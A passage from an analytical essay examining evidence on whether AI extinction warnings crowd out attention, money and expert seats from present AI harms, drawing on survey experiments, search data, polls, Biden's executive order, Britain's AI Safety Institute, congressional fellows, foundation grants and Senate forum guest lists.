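| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
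| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As expected, the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on perceived immediate risks are also positive, including the only one that is clearly significant. In Study 1, people who had just read about the end of humanity thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than people who had read nothing, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The effect was weaker in Study 3 and no longer significant after adjustment.

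The exception is the impact rating in Study 2. Participants who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, too small a difference to justify dismissing the result. Of the three questions, the one about impact is closest to the critics' concern, which is how much people think a harm matters. A plausible mechanism is contrast, since biased hiring software may look like a smaller problem to someone who has just read about extinction.

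But the drop did not recur in Study 3, where the estimate was slightly positive. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a small one. Study 3 is the better evidence about Americans because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, whereas participants in Study 2 rated only one from each category. But it had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect that exists mainly in Britain.

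In Study 3, participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the question literally, because human extinction would be worse than even widespread misinformation. Perhaps their answers partly reflected how real each danger seemed to them.

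### What a few headlines can show

These experiments are especially valuable because they provide a comparison that the rest of the debate lacks. The control group indicates how concerned people would be about present harms without extinction warnings, and random assignment means the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

However, the experiment estimated the effect of five more headlines on people who had already lived through 2023. By February 2024, the control group had had almost a year to hear about the pause letter, Hinton's warnings and the extinction statement. If those warnings had already lowered concern about biased software, they would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the drop. Answers given during one survey also can't show the effect of hearing such warnings repeatedly for months.

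The ratings also don't make participants choose between risks, as a voter must when deciding what to raise with a member of Congress. A participant can give both extinction and misinformation a ten. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank risks and to support a petition, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the three ratings.

The experiment also leaves out two steps of the Noema chain. Participants answered alone, so they couldn't copy the worries of their friends or favourite commentators. Reading about extinction also didn't replace other news they would have read. A newspaper that puts an extinction story on its front page may displace a story about a wrongful arrest, and readers then miss what they would have learned from it. A comparison with a control group that reads nothing can't capture that loss. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea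 that a frightening headline makes a person worry less about other things, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a year of such headlines changes what there is to read.

### Searches and followers

Online search data cover longer periods and include the effects of copying, but they have no control group. Swoboda and colleagues relied partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the side that worries about extinction. Grunewald looked at Google searches from January 2022 onwards for present harms, well-known AI ethics researchers and their organisations. Search interest in most of these was at least as high after the warnings of spring 2023 as before.

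Because a rising trend proves little, Grunewald tried to isolate the effect of the warnings with a simple causal model. In the model, searches for a topic such as copyright depend on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other causes that the data do not capture. Interest in AI generally also affects interest in existential risk. Holding general interest constant should therefore leave only the effect of interest in existential risk on searches for the topic, provided that the uncaptured causes are independent of each other.

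For most topics, the estimated effect could not be distinguished from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright (95 percent interval −0.4 to −0.1) and a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League (+0.1 to +0.5). A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Searches for "AI ethics" fell very slightly, while searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations.

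The copyright result is the most interesting for the critics, because Whittaker had said that the extinction statement pushed aside copyright infringement, among other subjects. Searches for copyright still rose strongly over the period, by 1.3 standard deviations. If the model were right, they would have risen further without the warnings.

But Grunewald says that the model is not accurate and that it probably leaves out confounders, which are causes that affect both kinds of search. If a Senate hearing covered both extinction and biased algorithms, for example, searches for both would rise, and the model would attribute the rise in searches about bias to the rise in searches about extinction. Confounding could just as easily have produced the negative figure for copyright, so neither estimate is strong evidence.

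Grunewald also found that AI ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the wave of warnings as before, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender around that time. This is good evidence that the warnings did not silence the critics, but weaker evidence about public concern for present harms. All three had become prominent opponents of the warnings, and some of their new followers may have been interested mainly in that dispute. Searches for Bender's name may also reflect interest in the dispute rather than in present harms such as those from hospital risk scores.

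Later search data cast doubt on whether extinction ever held much public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through both open letters and the British summit of November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Reports of this present harm seem to have raised public interest in regulation, which three years of extinction warnings had not done.

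### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the consultancy Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They studied this question because they want the public to demand policies against AI risks, including extinction. They suspected that warning of extinction was a poor way to build that demand, because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their lives.

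An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each asking them to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. The aim was to find out which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Unlike a rating scale, this method forces people to choose between themes, so it comes closer to the competition for attention that the critics describe.

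Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, and fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds, the group that liked it most. A theme that persuades so few people when presented alongside the others is unlikely to be drawing concern away from them.

The test supports the critics less than this might suggest. Respondents also tended to pick inequality and mental health as the least persuasive themes. Of the six themes, inequality is the closest to biased decisions and over-policed neighbourhoods, and none dealt with wrongful arrest or surveillance. If the public pays little attention to those harms, this may be because most people do not expect to suffer them, and ending talk of extinction would not change that.

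With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can also change a theme's result. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero. Trippenbach and colleagues were looking for a campaign strategy, so it would be useful for researchers who aren't planning a campaign to repeat the test. Still, their finding is not one that people campaigning about extinction would want, and it fits what Hoes and Gilardi's participants said about which harms seemed more likely.

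### Surveys before and after the warnings of autumn 2026

If extinction warnings lowered concern about AI's other harms, polls should show some sign of it after three years of warnings. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent by the summer of 2023. It has hardly changed since, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. The increase coincided with ChatGPT's rise, the release of GPT-4 and both open letters, so nobody can say how much of it the letters caused.

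Concern about particular harms has grown too. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Saad reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) that 27 percent of workers worry that technology will make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year.

Extinction remained a less common worry than present harms. When YouGov asked Americans in spring 2026 about technology in general, 41 percent were concerned that it would end the human race, but 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 76 percent about government surveillance. Travis M. compared 16 worries about AI in *What's scaring people about AI?* and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. When ONS (2026), Britain's national statistics office,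 asked adults in June about negative effects of AI, 81 percent named the difficulty of telling whether news is fake and 77 percent named the use of personal data without consent.

A new wave of warnings in September 2026, about AI agents escaping human control, made a rough natural experiment possible. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent, little changed from March. On that measure, at least, the warnings had not made people less concerned about the AI already in their lives.

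*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) described a poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also wanted the government to limit environmental harm. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covered a Chapman University survey in which Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than they feared climate change. Both results suggest that worries about AI tend to occur together.

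The change among liberals since 2023 also suggests that fear of extinction does not displace other concerns about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals are concerned about that outcome, up from 42 percent in 2023, while conservatives stayed almost level at 44 percent. Displacement should have made Democrats calmer about AI in general by now, but 53 percent of them call its risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

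None of this evidence is experimental, and comparisons between polls can easily mislead. The 41 percent in spring and the 73 percent in September come from different questions, one about technology causing the end of the human race and the other about whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, so the gap between them doesn't measure the warnings' effect. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that wording greatly changed the size of each camp, although the negative view was ahead in all five. The pollsters also asked far more about jobs, privacy and fake news than about biased software or false arrests, so concern about the last two could have fallen without any of these surveys detecting it.

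### From concern to political pressure

The last step in the chain, from public concern to pressure on politicians, is weak for every kind of AI risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presented a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25 percent of all voters expected extinction and left AI off their list, only about 2 percent expected it and listed AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. On these rounded figures, voters who expect extinction are barely more likely than other voters to treat AI as a political priority.

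A fear that produces so little pressure can't take much away from other causes. But widespread concern about misinformation or privacy doesn't guarantee government action either. In Trippenbach and colleagues' June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research finding that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome.

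Polls can't settle the distraction argument as a whole, mainly because a regulator's agenda can change while public opinion stays the same. The agenda depends on which reports reach the minister, which experts the staff know and how many officials are free. A committee could drop a hearing on face recognition to make room for one on runaway AI in a year when voters' concern about both increased.

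## Whether they use up lawmakers' time and funders' money

The crowding-out claim is stronger for institutions than for the public. A newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and biased software, but a committee with ten hearing days has to choose its subjects. An agency cannot quickly hire engineers who can audit a hiring tool, and a foundation that has allocated its budget for the year has little left to move. These limits ease with time, as legislatures set up new committees, universities train more engineers, and an alarming subject attracts donors who had never funded AI work. The claim is therefore most plausible over a year or two.

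To prove that warnings of catastrophe take time or money from documented harms, a critic would have to identify a resource that was running short, show that the warnings led someone to use part of it, and show that this part would otherwise have gone to those harms. A busy committee isn't enough to prove this. The last of the three steps is the hardest, because work on extreme risks may displace something else. Suppose that warnings lead a government to spend £100 million on catastrophic risk, of which £60 million is new money, £30 million comes from a scheme to help businesses adopt AI, and £10 million comes from work on biased systems. Work on documented harms has then lost only £10 million.

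The most convincing evidence would be a decision with a recorded reason. For example, a committee chair might postpone a face-recognition bill to make time for one on runaway AI, or a foundation might refuse to renew a grant because its board now prefers to fund work on extinction. It would also help to compare legislatures or funders that were equally interested in AI but differed in how much they were warned about catastrophe. The cases people cite are weaker evidence than these, though some come closer than others.

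### Biden's executive order

Defenders of the warnings often cite Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. If the warnings had taken over the White House's agenda, the order should have dealt mainly with runaway AI. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has eight guiding principles for federal agencies. The first is safety and security, including dangers from biotechnology and cyberattacks. Four of the others cover much of what the critics had asked for:

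- **Jobs:** employers should not use AI in ways that undermine workers' rights, worsen their jobs or subject them to undue surveillance.
- **Bias:** the administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantages people who are already denied equal opportunity, whether in hiring, housing or health care.
- **Fraud and consumer protection:** the government would enforce existing consumer law and add safeguards against fraud, discrimination and other harms.
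- **Privacy:** the government would ensure that the collection, use and retention of personal data was lawful and secure.

The order also covers extreme risks. It defines a class of large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception.

AI ethics researchers mostly welcomed the order. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive, which is great to see". *AI Snake Oil*, the newsletter Narayanan co-writes, said it was on balance good news for people who want AI development to be open. Scientific American, which had published Bender and Hanna's attack on "end-of-humanity hype" that August, reported that the order had some limitations but that every expert it consulted considered it a meaningful step forward. People who work on documented harms complained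 mainly that the order would be hard to enforce, or that it dealt too much with the uses of AI and too little with data and development.

So the warnings clearly did not push documented harms out of the administration's main statement on AI. But an executive order is a poor test of crowding out, because it has no fixed length. The drafters of this 36-page order could add a passage on bias without removing one on bioweapons. The officials who had to carry it out were scarce, though, and some of its requests on documented harms were not binding. Biden gave the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers 180 days to report on AI's effects on the labour market, but only encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, to consider using its powers to protect consumers and workers.

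It is also unclear what Biden would have signed without the warnings. The order's civil rights passages build on earlier work, including the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a February 2023 order on racial equity. A critic could argue that a narrower order on these harms was already coming and would have had the agencies' full attention. A defender of the warnings could answer that alarm about extreme risks made AI urgent enough for a presidential order, which helped the civil rights provisions. The text fits both accounts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much from how agencies divided their effort.

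Congress is a better place to look for crowding out, because its time is limited. Between June and November 2023, members introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference, workers' rights and the disclosure of AI-generated content, among other subjects, so they had not forgotten present harms. But introducing a bill takes much less of a legislature's time than hearings, negotiation and a floor vote, so the introductions are weak evidence about whether these bills later lost time to warnings of catastrophe.

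### Britain's taskforce and the House of Lords

In Britain the shift towards extreme risks is easier to follow, because ministers changed an institution's name and purpose. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) traces the steps. On 29 March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that underlie products like ChatGPT. In April it gave the taskforce £100 million to build British capability and encourage the use of safe models. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its job was to evaluate risks from the most advanced systems. In November, around the time of a summit focused on those risks, ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with a budget of about £400 million to the end of the decade.

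Over the same months the government disbanded two groups of outside advisers. The AI Council had promoted the growth and adoption of AI, and the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had advised on how society could benefit most from data and AI. The minister in charge, Viscount Camrose, told the committee that the government wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation.

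The new institute's budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, of which £4.8 million was for running costs such as salaries and the rest was for capital spending. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was running a £400,000 challenge on fairness in AI. This comparison overstates the imbalance, because the government had also announced £54 million for research on secure and trustworthy AI, and an official told the committee that the institute would study "societal harms" and work with professional ethicists.

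The committee's findings on staff are more useful to the critics. The government planned to rely on existing regulators to oversee AI, with a central team of officials to support and coordinate them. When the committee asked ten regulators about their staff, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which deals with discrimination, reported no AI governance specialists or data scientists. It wanted some but could not afford them. The central team had 23 people. In November 2023, eight months after the government promised the team, regulators who gave evidence did not know what shape it would take. The committee concluded that the delay reflected "prioritisation choices".

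This is probably the closest the dispute comes to a documented case of crowding out. A department with limited staff built a safety institute within months, while the help it had promised to the regulators responsible for bias came late. But the government published its plan to leave bias to existing regulators on the day the press began covering the pause letter, so the plan can hardly have been a reaction to the letter. The Commission might also have been short of data scientists anyway.

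The taskforce's money had not come from work on bias either. Ministers first presented the £100 million as a way to strengthen British AI and encourage its use, and those parts of the mission went back to the department when the institute took over. The shift to safety therefore most clearly displaced industrial policy, as in the £30 million example above.

The committee's own complaint was largely about that loss. In February 2024 it called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and said they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". UK Parliament told the public in a summary, *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), that a "robot apocalypse is not likely". The committee's immediate priorities included bias, data protection, copyright and online crime, but its main recommendation on strategy was to rebalance towards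 commercial opportunity. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the committee that the government had entered a "tunnel of safety and security risks". She was worried about neglect of skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors.

The committee also had weak evidence for the claim that existential fears distract from immediate harms. It cited a lawyer at Clifford Chance and a submission from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Neither showed that any particular work on bias had lost staff or money.

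The committee still wanted work on some extreme dangers. It defined catastrophic risk as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, and judged this unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish warning signs as an immediate priority and called for mandatory tests of the riskiest models. It saw talk of extinction specifically as the distraction, so people who cite the committee against all work on catastrophic risk are reading it too broadly.

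Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that the work remained balanced even though public rhetoric had changed, while Camrose admitted that the tone had veered between innovation and risk. Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, told the committee in May that the government was taking a balanced approach. Checking these claims of balance would require counting officials and spending by type of harm, before and after the turn to safety, and estimating what ministers had planned.

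### The fellows in Congress

In the United States, the argument about staff was over who paid them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with ties to effective altruism, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three chief allies on the subject had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a senator with a plan to license AI developers, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees that help write AI rules.

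The fellows' placements and the source of their funding were facts, and the arrangement was legal under a 1970 law that allows non-profits to pay for such fellows. Politico went further and described the fellows as close to an influence network that was pushing Washington towards long-term risks. Critics feared that this focus would divert Congress from more immediate rules on technology companies, but that was a prediction. The evidence that Lazzaro relays shows where the fellows sat and who paid them, but it includes no example of a hearing they prevented or a bill on present harms that stalled because of their advice.

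The fellowship's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism a month later in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had started the programme and given almost $3 million for its 2022 fellows, but Zwetsloot described the relationship as "really hands-off". By then the programme was a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with some other donors. Zwetsloot said it took no policy positions, let fellows and their host offices decide what to work on, and refused money from donors who wanted a particular policy outcome. One fellow's subject was how to audit AI tools for equity, and another had helped run the government's free Covid test and mask programme. Zwetsloot added that some of the AI companies' sharper critics are former employees.

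These assurances don't rule out bias in who gets recruited. A programme can give its fellows no instructions and still recruit mostly from circles that worry about catastrophe, and most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. But fellows and offices choose each other, so a senator who already worries about dangerous AI may ask for a fellow who knows about it. To tell whether fellows change an office's priorities or are chosen because of them, researchers would need to compare similar offices with and without fellows, before and after the placements began.

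The case is also weaker evidence of crowding out than it first appears. Expert staff are scarce in Congress, and a fellow paid by someone else adds to their number. A senator with a free AI adviser might do more about deepfakes and biased lending as well as bioweapons. Documented harms would get less attention only if the adviser drew the senator's limited time away from them, or if a committee followed the lead of the best-staffed offices and neglected the others. Both are plausible, but a list of placements can't establish either.

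Some of the criticism does not depend on whether the warnings distract from present harms. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. His objection would apply even if their work brought more attention to documented harms.

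The same article also links the network to Biden's order. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation and a former member of Horizon's advisory board, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. If Matheny meant the order Biden signed at the end of that month, people close to the network helped shape a document that also covered jobs, bias, fraud and privacy. In that case, they seem to have added a subject to the agenda rather than replaced one, although RAND could have affected officials' later priorities differently.

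### Grants before and after the warnings

If extinction warnings drew money away from work on documented harms, the critics' own organisations might have felt it first. Before 2023 the Ford Foundation had supported both Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Gebru's DAIR, and the MacArthur Foundation had supported DAIR. These are the grants the two foundations listed up to early November 2023, in millions of dollars:

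| Funder and recipient | 2019 to 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | 0.21 (2019); 0.20 (2020); 0.57 over five years (2021) | 1.33 over three years (August) |
| MacArthur, Algorithmic Justice League | none listed | 0.50 over two years (month unclear) |
| Ford, DAIR | 1.00 over three years (2021) | 1.10 over two years (August) |
| MacArthur, DAIR | 1.00 over two years (2021) | none listed |

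Averaged over their terms, Ford's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 a year to about $443,000, and its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. Ford made both August grants after the pause letter and the extinction statement. DAIR's funding looks weaker when MacArthur is included, because its 2021 grants from the two foundations together came to about $833,000 a year, and only Ford had made a new grant by early November. MacArthur may have renewed later.

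On 1 November 2023, the day the British summit opened, ten prominent American foundations announced that they would give a much larger sum, more than $200 million, to efforts that deal mainly with AI's present harms. They did not say over how many years they would give it.

These figures make it hard to believe that the warnings caused a collapse in funding, but they can't show what funding would have been without the warnings, which is H(0) in the earlier definition. ChatGPT had made foundations more interested in AI, so without the extinction warnings Ford might have given DAIR $2 million instead of $1.1 million, or the ten foundations might have pledged twice as much. It is just as possible that the warnings raised funding, because the foundations made their pledge partly to correct the direction of the debate.

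The timing is also uncertain. Grant-making can take many months, so officers at Ford may have settled on the August grants before the warnings could affect their decision, and MacArthur's 2023 grant may even have come before the pause letter. A pledge without a timetable may also include grants that the foundations had already planned. The two recipients are unusual too, because Buolamwini and Gebru are among the best-known critics of the industry, and the quarrel of 2023 made them better known. A small legal charity that helps people challenge automated benefit decisions could have had a much worse year without affecting these numbers.

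A more basic problem for the funding claim is that the two fields have had largely separate donors. If Open Philanthropy had spent less on AI safety, it would probably have given the money to its other causes rather than to the Algorithmic Justice League, and Ford was not the main funder of research on runaway AI. The two fields are more likely to compete for donors new to the subject. Someone who had become rich in technology and was alarmed by the news about AI in 2023 could have given to either field. Public research agencies also divide one budget among many kinds of work. Good evidence of crowding out would come from those donors and agencies, including the applications they rejected, rather than from a list of grants to established groups.

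## Who was invited to the hearings, forums and summits of 2023

Critics also argued that framing AI as an existential threat changes whom officials regard as experts. If lawmakers think of AI risk mainly as what the most powerful future systems might do, they will want to hear from people who build or try to forecast those systems. They won't invite a tenants' organiser who knows how screening software turns away Black applicants, because she has no special knowledge of runaway AI. *Nature*'s editors had expressed a similar fear in their June 2023 editorial.

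Invitations are easier to check than motives or budgets, because the organisers of the main events published guest lists. If the critics are right, events about extreme risks should have had more guests from companies, and fewer from civil society and unions, than similar events about harms AI already causes.

### Seven guest lists

The table covers two Senate hearings, the British summit at Bletchley Park and four of the nine AI Insight Forums. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the forums behind closed doors. Each person counts once, under the first affiliation on the official list. Business includes investors, consultancies and trade bodies, and civil society includes think tanks, charities and campaign groups. University research centres count as academia.

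The forum figures come from the participant lists that the Senate AI Working Group attached to its policy roadmap in May 2024. The Bletchley figures come from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists organisations rather than people and groups academia and civil society under one heading. The Bletchley row leaves out 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral bodies.

| Event | Business | Academia | Civil society | Labour | Business share |
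|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, 16 May | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Senate hearing, 25 July | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| First Insight Forum, 13 September | 19 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 61% |
| Forum on the workforce, 1 November | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| Forum on high-impact uses, 1 November | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 56% |
| Forum on "doomsday scenarios", 6 December | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 41% |
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November | 40 | 46 with civil society | (see academia) | 0 | 47% |

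The categories obscure some guests' backgrounds. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, counts as civil society because he came to the first forum as chair of a think tank. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote one of the first replies to the pause letter, counts as business because she works for the AI company Hugging Face. The official list for the first forum has 31 names, although reporters counted 22 guests, apparently because some guests brought colleagues. This makes little difference to the proportions. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) uses the count of 22 and puts the share from well-known technology companies at around 60 percent.

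### The Senate hearings

People mostly remember the May hearing for Sam Altman's testimony. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). After Altman proposed licences for the most capable models, Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The exchange is a clear example of a lawmaker treating the head of a company as the natural authority on how to regulate it.

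But extinction was not the reason Altman was there. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened with remarks on the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and deepening inequality, which are the critics' subjects. The witnesses still included two from companies and none from civil society. Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group, and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record only through letters they wrote.

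The same subcommittee's July hearing had fewer company witnesses. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists the witnesses as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three had warned publicly about extreme risks, and again nobody represented a union or a civil rights group. This fits a weaker version of the critics' claim, that seats go to people who forecast advanced AI, whether or not they also sell it.

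Six witnesses are too few to support a firm conclusion. The July hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), so these two sessions may not be typical even of that committee.

### Schumer's forums

The Insight Forums are a better test, because the same four senators hosted all nine within three months and gave each its own subject. The fourth was about high-impact uses, and its guests discussed hiring, housing, lending, health care and face recognition. The eighth was about "doomsday scenarios". If talk of extinction brings in companies in place of other guests, a larger share of the guests at the eighth forum should have come from business than at the fourth.

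The doomsday forum had a smaller share of industry guests than the high-impact forum, at 41 percent against 56. The gap depends partly on how one counts Mitchell and Cathy O'Neil, who runs a firm that audits algorithms, since both are better known as critics of harmful AI than as voices of industry. If they are not counted as industry guests, the high-impact forum's share falls to 44 percent, which is still slightly higher. Miller counted 44 industry guests among the 108 who attended the first six forums, which is also 41 percent, so the doomsday forum's industry share was typical.

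The subject affected which companies came. OpenAI and Anthropic sent people to talk about doomsday. The guests on high-impact uses came from firms such as Capital One, the online lender Upstart, the medical records company Epic and Clearview AI, which sells face-recognition software to police. Several people at the high-impact forum told Miller that Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, got a notable amount of speaking time. For both subjects, the senators invited people who make or use the systems under discussion. If the Senate dropped extinction and turned to wrongful arrests, it would therefore still hear from companies, though from different ones.

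The workforce forum is better evidence for the critics. Union leaders had five of the 15 places there, but only one of the 17 at the doomsday forum. Miller counted 13 union representatives among the 127 guests at the first seven forums, so more than a third of the union guests came to the one session about jobs. If Schumer had held nine forums on extreme risk, unions would probably have had far fewer places. But the high-impact forum also had only one union guest, so a focus on present harms does not reliably get workers invited either.

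Two of the forums that most favoured industry had little to do with extinction. The first forum covered jobs, elections, national security and health care, and 61 percent of its guests came from business. Miller thought the ninth forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced, with two civil liberties groups and one union among 21 guests. Schumer opened it with remarks about competition with China. The fame of the guests and the interests of defence contractors seem to have influenced these guest lists more than fear of runaway AI.

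The imbalance at the first forum mattered more because over 65 senators attended, while only two senators besides the hosts came to any part of the doomsday forum. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who spoke at the high-impact forum, told Miller that she was unhappy about the first guest list because that session was the most visible, but glad that later ones were more diverse.

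### What the guests did with their seats

Schumer began the doomsday forum by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). One participant called this "kind of surreal" in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), and some declined to answer. Russell told Miller that several people answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He was a little surprised that senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk. Schumer said afterwards that some guests were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected.

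A forum about extinction included business guests who denied the danger. This doesn't contradict the critics' point about who gets invited, but it shows that a company's presence is a poor guide to which risks its representative will emphasise.

Researchers who study documented harms were also invited, including some who had objected to the open letters. Deborah Raji attended the first forum, and Arvind Narayanan attended the fourth with Mitchell. Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had both worked on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, attended the second. Even the forum on doomsday scenarios included Janet Haven, who runs Data & Society, a research institute on the social effects of technology.

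Okezue Bell, another guest at the doomsday forum, led Fidutam, a civil society group with more than 1,500 members. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* made the distraction argument. It said that wealthy supporters of effective altruism put their resources into long-term risks, which diverts support from groups that fight algorithmic injustice and lets companies and governments continue to discriminate. Yet Fidutam also called the choice between near-term and long-term risks a false one and consulted the Future of Life Institute about safeguards for advanced AI. Bell told Miller that many guests had discussed whether dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones.

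Even those who were invited had little time to speak. At the high-impact forum, 16 people shared two hours. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about how banks' algorithms treat communities of colour but did not get a second chance to speak. Mitchell wrote back "EVERYTHING" when Miller asked what else she wished the group had discussed.

The policy roadmap that followed in May 2024, "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", disappointed many of the people who had been heard. Public Knowledge, whose president had spoken at the privacy forum, complained that it played down or omitted key public interest values. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that some people in industry praised it, including IBM's chief executive, who had been at the first forum. Everyone at the innovation forum had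 agreed that federal spending on AI research should reach at least $32 billion a year by 2026. If the roadmap neglected civil rights, promotion of the industry may have been more responsible than fear of catastrophe. Similarly, the turn to safety in Britain mostly displaced industrial policy.

### Bletchley Park and the letter to Sunak

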